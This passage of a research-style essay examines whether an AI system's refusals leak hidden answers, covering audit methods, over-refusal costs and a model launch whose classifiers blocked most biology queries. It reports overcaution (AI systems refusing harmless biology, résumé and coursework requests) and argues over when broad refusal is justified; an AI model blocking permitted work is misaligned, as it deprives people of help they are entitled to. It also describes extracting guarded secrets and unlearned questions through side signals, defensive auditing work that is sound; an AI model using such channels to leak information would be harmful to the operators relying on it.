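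In all four models, replies based on the same reasoning varied substantially less than replies based on different reasoning. This difference would not appear if the models decided before they started reasoning. With OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, replies based on the same reasoning hardly varied at all, so the reasoning had practically settled whether the model would refuse.

Yamaguchi and colleagues then looked at 32 requests per model where the reasoning had changed the outcome. The first sentence of reasoning often determined whether DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a small model trained to imitate a larger one, complied or refused, while the outcome was settled more gradually in GPT-OSS-20B. For one request, the DeepSeek model complied almost completely after one opening sentence and refused all 15 times after another with nearly the same meaning. The two models differ in both size and training,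 so it isn't clear which accounts for the contrast.

A refusal that depends on a chance choice of opening words reveals nothing about the answer if the model is equally likely to produce those words whatever the answer is. A gradual decision seems more worrying because the model might work out the answer before it finishes deciding. An early decision could also depend on the answer, since the model may already have it before writing anything. We can't tell from the experiment how often either problem occurs. It used requests for harmful help rather than questions with hidden yes-or-no answers, and it didn't test whether the reasoning contained the answer.

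Suppose a model tries to work out whether M produces H and succeeds in 60% of its attempts. When it succeeds, it refuses 95% of the time if the answer is "yes" (M is dangerous) and 5% of the time if it is "no" (M is harmless). In the other 40% of attempts, it decides without the answer and refuses half the time. Overall, it refuses 77% of the time if M is dangerous and 23% if M is harmless. Someone who asks the question in ten fresh conversations would expect about eight refusals if M is dangerous and two if it is harmless, so she could usually infer the answer from the number of refusals.

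To avoid this, a developer could train the model to identify the question's class first, and to stop reasoning if the class is protected. OpenAI trained GPT-OSS-20B to reason about written safety policies, so this approach might suit it fairly well. The policy's wording would matter, though. The model can settle "Does the question ask whether a method in family F produces H?" without the answer, but it may work the answer out to settle "would a true answer be harmful?"

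### Training on matched pairs

A developer could also train the model directly to ignore the answer, using pairs of examples that differ only in the hidden answer. In the simplest version, the answer is in a private note that the user can't see.

| Private note | User's question | Response to train |
|---|---|---|
| M produces H | Does M produce H? | Fixed refusal |
| M does not produce H | Does M produce H? | Fixed refusal |
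| M was first described in 1990 | When was M first described? | 1990 |
| M was first described in 2005 | When was M first described? | 2005 |

The refusal pair teaches the model to respond the same way whichever note it has. A model trained only on refusal pairs could succeed by ignoring all private notes or by refusing every question about M, so the training also includes the pair about dates.

If the developer wants to penalise differences directly, a simple penalty for each refusal pair is

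(r₁ − r₀)²,

where r₁ is the probability of refusal when the note gives the dangerous answer and r₀ is the probability when it gives the harmless one. The penalty is zero if the model always refuses, but also if it never does, so the training needs a separate reward for refusing the protected class. It should also compare the whole text of the responses, since two equally frequent refusals can still differ in wording.

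Private notes don't cover what a model learned in its original training. To test that, a developer could invent a few hundred methods, decide by coin flip which of them "produce H", and train the model on documents that state these invented facts. Because of the coin flips, the model couldn't guess the answers from the names. The developer could then teach the model to refuse questions about half of the methods and check whether it refuses questions about the rest equally often, whatever the answer. This would involve no real hazard, but success with invented facts might not carry over to real ones that the model has learned from many sources.

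The published work closest to this idea is on consistency training. In *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, Irpan, Turner, Kurzeja and colleagues (2025) train a model to behave the same way when a prompt gains an irrelevant addition, such as a leading question or text meant to get past its refusals. They use the model's own responses as training data. One version makes the model's outputs match, and the other its internal states. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, both versions reduced the influence of these additions. They worked equally well against sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), but matching outputs worked better against attempts to get past refusals.

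For hidden answers, matching outputs would aim to stop the model from using the answer, while matching internal states would also aim to remove the answer from the model's state at that point. Answer-independence requires only that the model not use the answer. Removing it might also help prevent leaks in harmless outputs, but the model may need the same fact for questions it is supposed to answer.

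The comparison with consistency training is also weaker here, because a leading question is irrelevant nearly everywhere, while a hidden answer is irrelevant only to the decision to refuse. The model has to learn when to ignore the answer, and consistency training may not teach that. *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity* (2026) reports that models learn to follow cues less without learning which cues to follow. *Position* (2026), which argues for making models more self-consistent, cites a finding that such training can even increase sycophancy in models built for testing.

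Training a model to keep one particular secret is not a substitute for training it with varied secrets. *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025) describes models trained to keep a secret, with adversarial examples used to discourage disclosure. One model had to give hints about a secret word without revealing it, and its hints made the word easy to infer. Training with a single secret never includes the same conversation with a different secret, so it doesn't show the model which parts of its behaviour should stay the same when the secret changes.

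A limited search found no published test of training on pairs that differ only in the hidden answer. It is therefore unknown whether a model trained this way would refuse uniformly on unseen questions, or whether the answer would start to affect something the pairs didn't cover.

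## Testing whether refusals depend on the answer

An auditor can also use pairs that differ only in the hidden answer to test a finished system, however its developer trained it. To check directly whether refusals depend on the answer, the auditor asks the same question many times with the dangerous answer in place and many times with the harmless one, then compares the refusal rates.

### Swapping a private note

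The test is easiest when the answer is in private context, because the auditor can edit it.

1. Choose a question from a protected class, such as "does M produce H?", and fix everything the user can see, including any earlier messages.
2. Write two private notes that are identical except that one gives the dangerous answer and the other gives the harmless one.
3. Decide what will count as a refusal before seeing any responses.
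4. For each trial, pick a note at random, start a fresh conversation, and send the question through the whole system, including its classifiers.
5. Have someone who doesn't know which note was in place sort the responses. Then compare the refusal rates for the two notes.

The random order matters because commercial services change without much warning. *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models* leaves two Grok models out of its later tests because xAI had retired them and silently redirected requests that used their names. An auditor who ran all the dangerous notes before such a change and all the harmless ones after it would be comparing two different systems.

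The wording of the notes also matters. If only one contains the word "harmful", that word might trigger a refusal even if the note's meaning doesn't affect the model's decision. The refusal would still leak the answer if the operator's real documents use the same word, but the auditor would misjudge the cause. To avoid this, she could write "M: result 1" in every note and add a key that defines result 1 as "produces H" in half of the trials and "does not produce H" in the other half. Both sets of trials would then contain nearly the same words.

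Trials with no note are also useful. If the system refuses more often with either note than without one, a refusal reveals that the system has an answer. Before trusting a finding of no difference, the auditor should run the test on a version of the system deliberately instructed to refuse only when the note gives the dangerous answer, because a test that misses this leak will also miss a subtler one.

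### Facts the auditor cannot change

The auditor can't edit a fact that the model learned in training. She could compare questions about real methods, some dangerous and some harmless, but the methods would also differ in other ways, such as how well known they are or how alarming their names sound.

The auditor can avoid this problem by using invented methods, like those suggested earlier for training, and teaching them to two copies of the same model. For each method, the auditor flips a coin to decide which copy is taught that the method produces H and which is taught that it does not.

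| Invented method | What copy A learns | What copy B learns |
|---|---|---|
| Method 1 | produces H | does not produce H |
| Method 2 | does not produce H | produces H |
| Method 3 | does not produce H | produces H |
| Method 4 | produces H | does not produce H |

Both copies then get the same questions. Every method is dangerous in one copy and harmless in the other, so its name can't explain a difference in refusal rates between dangerous and harmless methods. If copy A refuses more often overall, this raises both rates about equally. With 600 invented methods and one question about each, the two copies provide 600 trials with a dangerous answer and 600 with a harmless one.

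Equal refusal rates are informative only if each copy has learned its own version of the facts, so the auditor has to check this. The auditor could use an internal probe or ask questions in a setting where the refusal policy doesn't apply. A separate classifier may have learned real methods from its own training, but it won't have learned the invented ones unless someone trains it on them too. Without that training, the result covers only the main model.

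Even then, the test may understate the leak, because a model may use real, widely documented facts more readily than invented ones. Only someone who can train the model can run this test, which for most commercial systems means the developer.

### How many trials

Small differences in refusal rates require many trials. Suppose a system refuses 2% of the time when the answer is harmless and 5% of the time when it is dangerous. By the usual standards, a test should have at most a 5% chance of reporting a difference when there is none, and an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it exists. The number of trials needed for each answer is approximately

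n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₀(1 − p₀)] / (p₁ − p₀)²,

where p₁ is the refusal rate for the dangerous answer and p₀ is the rate for the harmless one. The 1.96 corresponds to the 5% standard and the 0.84 to the 80% standard. With rates of 5% and 2%, this is 7.84 × 0.0671 / 0.0009, or about 585. A slightly more exact formula gives 588, so the auditor should plan for about 590 trials per answer, or 1,180 in total.

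The table gives the number of trials for other pairs of rates. It also shows how much a refusal would raise someone's estimate of the probability of danger if that estimate started at 5%.

| Refusal rate if harmless | Refusal rate if dangerous | Trials per answer | Probability of danger after a refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 3% | 3,800 | 7% |
| 2% | 5% | 590 | 12% |
| 20% | 50% | 40 | 12% |
| 50% | 55% | 1,600 | 5.5% |
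| 95% | 98% | 590 | 5.2% |

A refusal reveals as much when the refusal rates are 2% and 5% as when they are 20% and 50%, because the ratio is 2.5 in both cases. But the auditor needs about fifteen times as many trials to detect the leak at the lower rates. In the last row, a refusal reveals almost nothing, but a reply is 2.5 times as likely when the answer is harmless, so a reply would lower the probability of danger from 5% to 2%. An auditor of a system that nearly always refuses should therefore look closely at the few replies it gives.

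These numbers are valid only if the trials are independent. Asking one question 590 times measures the refusal rate for that question precisely, but gives little information about the rest of the class. It is usually better to ask many different questions a few times each, and to compare the two answers within each question.

### What a null result shows

Suppose the auditor runs 590 trials per answer and the system refuses 20 times in each set, or 3.4% of the time. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about −2 to +2 percentage points. The true rates might therefore be 2.4% and 4.4%, in which case a refusal would nearly double the odds of danger. Even if the true rates were 2% and 5%, the test would have had a one-in-five chance of missing the difference.

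A better approach is to decide in advance on the largest acceptable ratio, and to pass the system only if the whole confidence interval is below it. This is easiest for a class that the system always refuses. If it refuses in all 590 trials for each answer, the auditor can be 95% confident for each answer that the true refusal rate is above 99.5%. A refusal could then change the odds by only about half a percent. If the system never refuses in 1,180 trials, she knows that refusals are rare but not how much one would reveal.

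The interval can also be far too narrow if the questions resemble each other. *BioFirewall* (Ali, Delhibabu and Nelson, 2026) describes a program that screens plans for editing genomes. The program refused none of 288 legitimate plans, so if the plans were independent, its true refusal rate for legitimate plans like these would be below about 1% with 95% confidence. But 280 of the plans came from one template with different gene names filled in, and the whole set used only three templates. Treating each template as a single trial raises the upper limit to 63%. An auditor who fills 600 method names into one sentence has the same problem if she wants to draw conclusions about other wordings.

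Averages can also hide a leak. On half of its questions, a system might refuse more often when the answer is dangerous, and on the other half less often, so that the overall rates match. Someone who knew the pattern could still learn from each refusal. The auditor should therefore check whether the refusal rate on each question changes with the answer by more than chance would explain. If she tests many questions or classes separately, she should expect some false alarms, about one in every twenty tests at the 5% standard.

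Finally, a null result applies only to the version of the system she tested and to the way it received the answer, whether through a private note or training.

### Refusals to screen toxins

Ali and colleagues also provide some of the clearest published numbers on how refusals vary with the true answer, although they were studying whether language models could screen protein sequences for danger. In each request, they showed a model one sequence and asked it to answer "allow", "flag" or "refuse". The sequences came from a public database, and 482 were toxins and 362 were harmless.

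The relevant refusals are those where a model declined to do the screening at all. Ali and colleagues counted these separately from "refuse" verdicts by looking for stock phrases such as "I can't help" in replies with no structured verdict. They also kept refusals separate from missing responses and technical failures, as an auditor should.

| Model | Declined to screen toxins | Declined to screen harmless sequences | Ratio | Probability of a toxin after a refusal, starting from 5% |
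|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 76.3% | 6.6% | 11.5 | 38% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 82.8% | 37.6% | 2.2 | 10% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0% | 0% | – | no refusals |

Sonnet refused toxins slightly more often than Opus did, but a refusal from Sonnet is much weaker evidence that a sequence is a toxin, because Sonnet also refused many harmless sequences. Toxins made up 57% of the test set, 75% of the sequences Sonnet refused, and 94% of those Opus refused.

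Sonnet's refusals were more informative than its verdicts. It agreed to screen 83 of the toxins and flagged only two of them. Counting each refusal as a warning would have caught 83% of the toxins, but would also have raised false warnings for 38% of the harmless sequences. Ali and colleagues caution that a refusal is a policy response that correlates with hazard, and doesn't show that the model screened the sequence.

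Haiku never refused, so users couldn't infer the answer from whether it refused. But this isn't a success for a refusal policy, because Haiku also allowed all 482 toxins, often describing them as defensins or other antimicrobial proteins. It probably behaved the same way whatever the answer was because it couldn't work the answer out.

The ratios for Opus and Sonnet don't prove that their refusals are answer-dependent in the strict sense. Each request contained a different sequence, and the sequence determines whether the protein is a toxin, so nobody can keep the question fixed and change the answer. The models may have been reacting to simple features that the asker could also check. Ali and colleagues tested a classifier that used only the proportions of amino acids in each sequence, and it ranked a random toxin above a random harmless protein about 93% of the time. An asker could learn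 a lot from a refusal, but might learn little if they had already done that calculation. Comparing toxins with harmless proteins of similar length and composition would come closer to the matched test.

The size of the effect is also uncertain. In a separate run on 200 of the same sequences, Opus refused 71% of the toxins and 18% of the harmless ones. At that ratio of 3.9, a refusal would raise a 5% probability that a sequence is a toxin to 17% instead of 38%. Ali and colleagues sent each request only once per run and note that identical requests can get different verdicts, so they can't say how much of the variation is due to chance.

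### Wording, length, delay and stage

A system that refuses at equal rates can still leak the answer through how it refuses. Suppose a system refuses every question about the 2,000 candidate methods, but 30% of its refusals for dangerous methods arrive partway through a reply, compared with 5% for harmless ones. An auditor who only counts refusals will find a rate of 100% for both and miss the difference. If 5% of the methods are dangerous, a late refusal multiplies the odds that a method is dangerous by six, which raises the probability to 24%.

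The same trials can test for this if the auditor keeps more than a yes or no from each one.

| Signal | What to record | What to compare |
|---|---|---|
| Wording | The full text of the refusal | Whether a classifier can tell which note was in place |
| Length | Characters shown, and any token count in the usage record | Averages and spread for each note |
| Delay | Time to the first word and to the end | Averages and spread for each note |
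| Stage | Whether the refusal came before, during or after a reply, and any policy area or fallback notice | The share of refusals in each category |

The auditor can train a classifier to predict the note from a refusal's wording, using some of the refusals for training and the rest for testing. With equal numbers of both notes, the classifier should be right about half the time if the wording reveals nothing. Detecting an accuracy of 55% by the usual statistical standards takes about 780 test refusals. The training and test sets should contain different questions, so that the classifier can't succeed by memorising them.

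Detecting a difference in delay can require fewer trials. If response times typically vary by 200 milliseconds around their average, about 250 trials per answer are enough to detect an average difference of 50 milliseconds. Busy periods on the servers add noise, but the random order of the notes spreads it over both answers.

A fixed refusal message removes differences in wording and visible length, but refusals can still differ in how long they take and at what stage they happen. For example, a model might reason for longer before sending the same message when the answer is dangerous. The operator could prevent this by sending every refusal in the class after the same delay, or by having an input classifier refuse before the model starts.

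### Guessing a secret from the replies

*Inadvertent Context Leakage* frames leakage as a guessing game that works even if the auditor doesn't know in advance which signal carries the leak. A referee randomly picks a model and a private context, which may or may not have some property. A player sends the model a set number of prompts, reads the replies, and guesses whether the context has the property. The player may first practise on the same model, using private contexts that the player supplies, to learn how the property affects the replies. If the player can guess better than chance, the replies leak information about the property.

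This becomes a test of refusals if the property is "the answer is dangerous" and the player may ask only the protected question. The player can then use any helpful combination of wording, length and other differences.

The paper used the game to test ordinary replies, giving eight commercial models a secret number and instructions to protect it. The models refused all 160 direct requests for the number, but classifiers trained on their replies to unrelated requests could often recover it. In the best set-ups, the classifiers identified every two-digit test secret from Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. With four digits, where a random guess is right once in 10,000 tries, they recovered 82% of the secrets from Opus and 44% from Gemini. They did no better than chance on four-digit secrets from GPT-5.4 nano and Grok 4.1 Fast.

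According to the paper, the leak occurs because a model told to protect a value tends to avoid it, and this avoidance is visible in its other output. Across the eight models, those that avoided the secret more also leaked more, although this mostly reflects the difference between the leaky and resistant models. Other numbers in the same private context stayed at chance, so the leak came from protecting the value and not just from having it in context.

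Stronger instructions could make the leak worse. When a long, formal policy told Opus 4.6 to protect a two-digit secret, a classifier identified 64% of the digits. With a one-line instruction, it identified 5%, which is below the 10% expected from guessing. Gemini 3.1 Pro leaked about the same amount whichever instruction it was given. An auditor should use the operator's actual instructions, because a simplified version could give a very different result.

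Another experiment isolated some of the side signals. It used 178 real user prompts and a one-digit secret, and removed every digit from the replies before the classifiers saw them. Classifiers given only the response length identified the secret 51% of the time with Opus 4.6 and 41% of the time with GPT-5.4, compared with 10% for guessing. All six models tested leaked the secret through at least one signal other than the digits. Classifiers trained with shuffled secrets did no better than chance, so the method is unlikely to have produced the result.

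In a test with memories stored about a single user, a language model looked for explicit mentions of each memory in replies by Opus 4.6. Its detection rate exceeded its false alarm rate by 6 percentage points. A classifier trained on Opus 4.6's replies achieved a gap of 32 points, partly by detecting memories that the replies never mentioned. These were full replies, and a one-sentence refusal can reveal a secret in far fewer ways, but the results are a good reason not to rely on reading refusals for hints.

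Refusing to discuss a secret can itself reveal information about it. Serpa, Rocha and Pedrini (2026) report in *Eight in Ten LLMs Leak System-Prompt Secrets* that one model's behaviour while guarding a secret could serve as an oracle, a source of feedback that helps an outsider work out the secret.

### Refusals by models trained to forget

Unlearning raises a related problem, because the list of things the model refuses to discuss may itself be secret. If a hospital's assistant has unlearned the connection between a patient and HIV treatment, an unusual refusal to a question about both reveals it. In *Extracting Forgotten Prompts from Targeted Unlearned Models*, Au, Kurmanji and colleagues (2026) investigated whether outsiders could find such refusals without knowing what the model had forgotten.

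The researchers used three language models, three unlearning methods and three collections of test questions. In the main experiments, each model had unlearned facts about one person or item, or about one pair of them. The researchers identified the unlearned subject in every run using only the text of the models' replies. They also recovered an average of 86% to 95% of the unlearned questions, depending on the collection.

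Some of the researchers' assumptions made the forgotten questions easier to recover. The outsider had the questions that the model was still supposed to answer, and the forgotten subject appeared in those too. A recovered question only had to match the topic of a forgotten one, as judged by another language model. Between 32% and 42% of the recovered questions were false leads, which the model refused although they weren't on the list.

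The unlearning methods differed in how precisely their refusals marked the forgotten material. LUNAR, which steers a model towards its ordinary "I don't know" replies, led to the fewest wrong candidates, at 20% of the researchers' list, but they recovered only 78% of its forgotten questions. With the other two methods, DPO and NPO, refusals spread to more neighbouring questions. This made the list less exact, with roughly 40% to 50% of candidates wrong, but it didn't hide the forgotten questions, and the researchers recovered about 95% of them.

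The usual tests of unlearning don't detect whether refusals depend on the answer, because they check whether the model still gives the forgotten answers. On one collection, models trained with NPO scored zero for overlap with the forgotten answers, which is a perfect result, but Au and colleagues still recovered 96% of the forgotten questions.

A developer could adapt the matched test by training several copies of a model, each to forget a different subject, and asking all of them the same questions. The hidden answer is the subject each copy forgot. If each copy refuses questions about the subject it forgot and answers the rest, its refusals reveal that subject. The copies would pass if they all refused the same class of questions, such as every question linking a patient to a treatment.

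## Measuring the cost of refusing harmless questions

A system that treats every question in a class alike can pass the matched test, but only by refusing many questions with harmless answers. Suppose a class contains 1,000 questions, ten of which have dangerous true answers. A perfect answer-dependent filter would refuse only those ten, and so reveal them. An answer-independent policy that refuses the whole class hides which ten they are, but it also refuses the 990 harmless questions.

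### What 990 refusals cost

How much harm these refusals do depends first on how common dangerous answers are. In the last column of this table, we assume that each refusal of a harmless question makes someone spend ten minutes looking elsewhere.

| Dangerous answers in 1,000 | Harmless refusals | Harmless refusals per dangerous answer withheld | Time lost per dangerous answer withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
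| 1 | 999 | 999 | 166.5 hours |
| 10 | 990 | 99 | 16.5 hours |
| 100 | 900 | 9 | 1.5 hours |
| 500 | 500 | 1 | 10 minutes |

If ten of the answers are dangerous, people lose sixteen hours of their time for each dangerous answer withheld, which seems a small loss when that answer could kill many people. But if no other source has the answers and each one takes a day of laboratory work to find, they lose 99 working days per dangerous answer.

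Other sources also reduce what a refusal achieves, since a malicious asker can use them too. The earlier test for refusing a class can include both effects:

p × harm × (1 − d) > (1 − p) × benefit × (1 − b),

where d is the share of the harm that someone could do anyway using other sources, and b is the share of the benefit that harmless askers could get from them. Suppose p is 1%, a dangerous answer does 200 units of harm, and a harmless one is worth 1 unit.

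| Harm possible anyway (d) | Benefit available anyway (b) | Harm prevented per refusal | Benefit lost per refusal | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 2 | 0.99 | refuse |
| 90% | 90% | 0.2 | 0.099 | refuse |
| 90% | 0% | 0.2 | 0.99 | answer |
| 0% | 90% | 2 | 0.099 | refuse |

A source that helps harmless and malicious askers equally doesn't change the decision, but it means a wrong decision does less harm. The case for refusing is strongest in the last row, where harmless askers can get most of what they need elsewhere and malicious ones can't.

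These figures count each question once. For every person who asks about designing a molecule, thousands may ask what a blood test result means, so an operator should count requests instead. Even then, a student's homework counts as much as a drug project.

### The launch of Claude Fable 5

Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 with safeguards that, by its account, intentionally blocked almost all biology queries. This is a large real-world example of refusing harmless questions, although Anthropic built the safeguards to prevent misuse, not to make refusals independent of the answer.

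Anthropic's main reason for the broad block was that a catastrophe would be far worse than many needless blocks. It also argued that harmful and beneficial research can look alike. For example, the blood-pressure drug captopril came from work on toxic components of snake venom. Anthropic says that waiting for better classifiers would have delayed the whole model by weeks or months. The broad block let people in other fields use the model at once.

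This last argument is reasonable, but it compares the block only with releasing nothing. It doesn't show that the block had to be so broad, or how much harm its broadest part prevented.

Anthropic said in its launch announcement, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), that its safeguards triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average, but *Claude's Benchmark Problems* gives much higher figures from some independent testers.

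| What the figure covers | Share refused or sent to another model |
|---|---|
| All sessions, according to Anthropic | under 5% |
| Tasks in Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index | about 8% |
| Tasks in Agents' Last Exam, a test of long projects | about 35% |
| Vals AI's biology and cybersecurity questions | nearly 100% |

These figures are compatible. Most people don't ask about biology, so the average refusal rate over all sessions can be low even when a biologist gets almost no help from the model.

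When Vals AI counted refusals as failures instead of scoring the fallback model's answers, Fable 5's overall index score fell only from 75.14% to 74.92%. But on GPQA Diamond, a graduate science test, the same change lowered its score by about 38 percentage points and moved it from second place to 94th. The safeguards must have blocked at least that share of the questions, because the drop includes only blocked questions that the fallback model answered correctly.

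Testers had to decide whether they were measuring Fable 5 alone or the service a customer would get. In Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, they had to search separate logs to see which model had done a task. They couldn't test Mythos 5 because only vetted partners had access to it. Broad refusal therefore also makes it harder for outsiders to check the abilities that are supposed to justify it.

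### The critics' case

pharmaphorum's *Anthropic puts life sciences at heart of new AI model* reports that Anthropic promoted Fable 5 as a tool for drug discovery, and that AI researchers quickly objected when they learned that it would redirect questions about biological and chemical research. The people with most to gain from one of the model's advertised strengths were therefore among those who couldn't use it.

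Others complained about blocks on requests with no obvious connection to risk. *It blocked us at 'hello' Anthropic Fable 5 refusing innocuous prompts* cites user reports of blocks on editing a security architect's résumé and on work involving software for managing laboratories that do no research. Derya Unutmaz, an immunologist at the Jackson Laboratory, wrote that the word "cancer" had triggered the biology safeguard. These individual reports can't show how often such blocks occur, but they fit Anthropic's description of what it blocked.

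The most detailed criticism is *Anthropic, please don’t ruin bio for everyone*, a guest post by an anonymous biologist that Cremieux published while Fable 5 was offline because of a US export control directive. The biologist describes blocks on questions about personal health and undergraduate coursework, and suggests that even a history of interest in biology could lead to refusals on everything. This is plausible because the classifiers also read a user's stored memory.

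The biologist worries more that governments could require such restrictions on every new model, and that this would slow the search for new treatments. Counting refusals doesn't measure this harm. If a treatment arrives a year late, the operator's records don't show the patients who needed it, most of whom never asked the model anything.

The post also accuses Anthropic of making strong claims about biological risk without showing much competence in biology. This accusation is harder to judge from outside. In September 2026, the company reported that Mythos 5.1, the successor to Mythos 5, still had not reached the next risk tier for chemical and biological weapons in its safety policy. A critic could reasonably ask why most research should stay blocked when the model is below that tier. Anthropic answers that the model can already give a malicious user significant help, but the public has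 to take much of the evidence on trust.

### The safety margin

Many of the needless blocks came from what Anthropic calls a safety margin, which is a set of probably harmless requests that the classifier blocks in case some are harmful.

Suppose a classifier scores each request from 0 to 100 for risk. Dangerous requests score between 40 and 95, and harmless ones between 0 and 60. An operator who blocks everything above 50 misses the dangerous requests that score between 40 and 50. Blocking everything above 30 catches them all, but also stops every harmless request that scores between 30 and 60.

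In a post about cybersecurity, Anthropic says it can adjust the size of the margin and made Fable 5's larger than those of earlier models. A request had to look very clearly safe to get through. The classifiers blocked a large fraction of even the cybersecurity requests that the company considered low-risk.

A safety margin and an answer-independent policy both lead to refusals of harmless questions, but for different reasons. The margin allows for a classifier's mistakes, so it can be smaller if the classifier is better. An answer-independent policy would have to refuse the 990 harmless questions even with a perfect classifier, because refusing only the other ten would reveal which ones they are.

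### The update of August 2026

On 7 August 2026, Anthropic announced a new version of the biology classifier. Staff had rewritten its rules to describe harmless uses in detail, consulted experts inside and outside the company, and retrained it. In the company's own tests, biology-related fallbacks fell by about 85%. People could now ask Fable 5 about symptoms, laboratory results and school biology with far fewer interruptions, and clinicians could get more help with their work. Questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to the weaker model, so Anthropic said Fable 5 was not yet usable for professional biology research or drug development.

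The announcement implies that the 85% reduction covers all biology fallbacks. If so, it supports the critics, because at least 85 of every 100 requests blocked by the old classifier would have been ones the company was willing to answer two months after launch, assuming that people asked for similar things before and after the change. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* describes the figure more narrowly, as an 85% reduction for harmless requests about elementary biology and medicine, in which case total fallbacks may have fallen by less.

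Neither announcement gives the rate at which the classifier misses dangerous requests. Anthropic says only that it verified the new version would "generally trigger" for harmful and dual-use research content. Without a miss rate, the 85% drop in blocks could come from either a much better classifier or a much weaker one. Suppose the old classifier blocked 1,000 requests, ten of them dangerous, and the new one blocks 150. If the new one still blocks all ten, the update removed only needless blocks. Switching the old classifier off for a random 85% of requests would have reduced blocks just as much, but it would have let through eight or nine of the dangerous requests.

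Anthropic's description is much closer to the first case, but outsiders can't tell how close. The company could publish a useful figure without revealing how to evade the classifier. For example, if the classifier missed none of 300 varied dangerous test requests, the company could say with 95% confidence that it misses less than about 1% of requests like those. The Next Web's *‘Access versus catastrophe’* called the update "a careful bet", but nobody outside the company can work out the odds from the announced figures.

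Fable 5.1 followed in September and used the August biology safeguards. The latest version, Fable 5.2, appeared on 9 November 2026. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), Anthropic recorded about 40% fewer biology blocks than with Fable 5.1 in early testing, and about 55% fewer blocks overall. If the new reduction in biology blocks and the August one cover similar requests, about nine biology blocks remain for every hundred at launch. Most biology research is still blocked. Anthropic says the new safeguards are as robust as the previous ones, but the article gives no miss rate for them either.

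### What a more precise classifier reveals

These updates lead to fewer refusals of harmless questions, but each refusal may now reveal more because the filter is more precise. The second point is an inference, and Anthropic has not reported testing it.

In the class of 1,000 questions with ten dangerous answers, a broad classifier might block 99% of the dangerous questions and 95% of the harmless ones. A blocked question would then have about a 1% chance of being dangerous, the same as any question in the class. An improved classifier that still blocks 99% of the dangerous questions but only 14% of the harmless ones would block about 800 fewer harmless questions. It would also raise the chance that a blocked question is dangerous to about 6.7%, more than six times as high as with the broad classifier.

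How much a block reveals depends on how the classifier became more precise. Suppose 850 of the questions are about school biology and medicine, where everybody knows the answers are harmless, and the other 150 are about research. A public rule that blocks all the research questions refuses 140 harmless ones, about as many as the improved classifier did. The probability of danger after a block is again 6.7%, but this time the block reveals nothing, because anyone could have worked out from the subject alone that ten of the 150 answers were dangerous.

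Under Anthropic's August update, refusals seem to depend partly on the question rather than the hidden answer, since the company named subjects that stay blocked and an asker can usually tell whether her question is about virology. But the company also says the classifier has become better at detecting subtle differences between harmless and dual-use requests. If the asker can't see those differences herself, she may learn something new from a block.

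Charging for blocked requests would do little to stop someone from collecting this information. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation*, the company bills for biology requests it blocks before any output, to disrupt coordinated attacks on its safeguards. At Fable 5.1's price of $10 per million input tokens, asking about all 2,000 candidate methods in the earlier example would cost about $20, even if each question were 1,000 tokens long. Ordinary users also pay for mistaken blocks. Anthropic says biology is one of the categories with the fewest false positives, but gives no rates.

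### Over-refusal benchmarks

Researchers measure needless refusals with collections of questions that a model should answer. Röttger and colleagues released one of the first, XSTest, in 2023. It has 250 harmless prompts, many of which resemble dangerous ones, such as a question about how to "kill" a running Python program. It also has 200 unsafe counterparts, so a model can't score well by answering everything.

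Later collections are larger because language models write most of the prompts. For OR-Bench (2024), Cui and colleagues had a model rewrite harmful requests as harmless ones that still sounded suspicious, then used other models to remove any that remained harmful. This produced about 80,000 prompts. FalseReject (2025) has about 16,000 and adds example responses that developers can use for training.

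These benchmarks all count refusing a harmless prompt as an error. An answer-independent policy refuses some harmless questions by design, so it will make many errors on any test that includes harmless questions from the classes it refuses. In the class of 1,000, it would refuse all 990 harmless questions and score zero, while the perfect answer-dependent filter would get full marks even though it would reveal all ten dangerous answers.

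A well-designed policy could still do well on much of XSTest. The wording of the question about the Python program shows that it is harmless, so a policy that bases its decision on the question has no reason to refuse it. The conflict arises only when the question looks the same whether its answer is harmless or dangerous.

The toxin-screening experiment by Ali and colleagues shows how an over-refusal score can mislead an auditor. If the auditor scored only the harmless sequences, Claude Haiku 4.5 would rank first, although it also allowed every toxin. Claude Opus 4.8 would rank above Claude Sonnet 5, although Opus's refusals revealed more.

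A fairer score would count refusals of harmless questions separately depending on whether they fall inside the operator's published classes. Refusals outside those classes are errors, while those inside are a drawback of the policy, and the operator should report how many there are and defend them. Within the classes, the auditor should also check that the refusal rate is the same for dangerous and harmless answers. A single over-refusal score combines these measurements and encourages developers to make refusals depend on the answer.

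### Narrower classes

An operator can refuse fewer harmless questions, without looking at the answers, by refusing fewer subjects. In the example with 850 school and medical questions, answering those questions reduces the harmless refusals from 990 to 140 and releases no dangerous answers. This works so well only because the public already knows which questions are harmless. If the dangerous answers were spread evenly over all the originally refused questions, answering the 850 would release eight or nine of them.

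Narrowing a class of refused questions also doesn't help people whose questions remain in it. After Anthropic's August update, students had much less reason to complain, but virologists were in nearly the same position as before.

### Verified access

Another way is to decide based on who is asking. In 2025, Anthropic exempted some users from its classifiers after checking their organisations' legitimacy, information security and compliance with its policies. Its Life Sciences Verification Program now gives vetted professionals access to Claude models with more permissive biology safeguards. In September 2026, the company announced that it had enrolled the first participants in partnership with the US government. By November, organisations could apply for access to Mythos 5.2, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

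Vetting lowers the expected harm from a dangerous answer without changing the probability that the answer is dangerous. In the research class above, that probability is 10 in 150, or 6.7%. If a dangerous answer given to a member of the public does 200 units of harm on average, the expected harm of answering a question is 13.3 units and the expected benefit is 0.93, so the system should refuse without anyone having looked at the answer. If vetting reduces the average harm to 10 units, the expected harm falls to 0.67 and the system should answer, again without anyone having looked at the answer.

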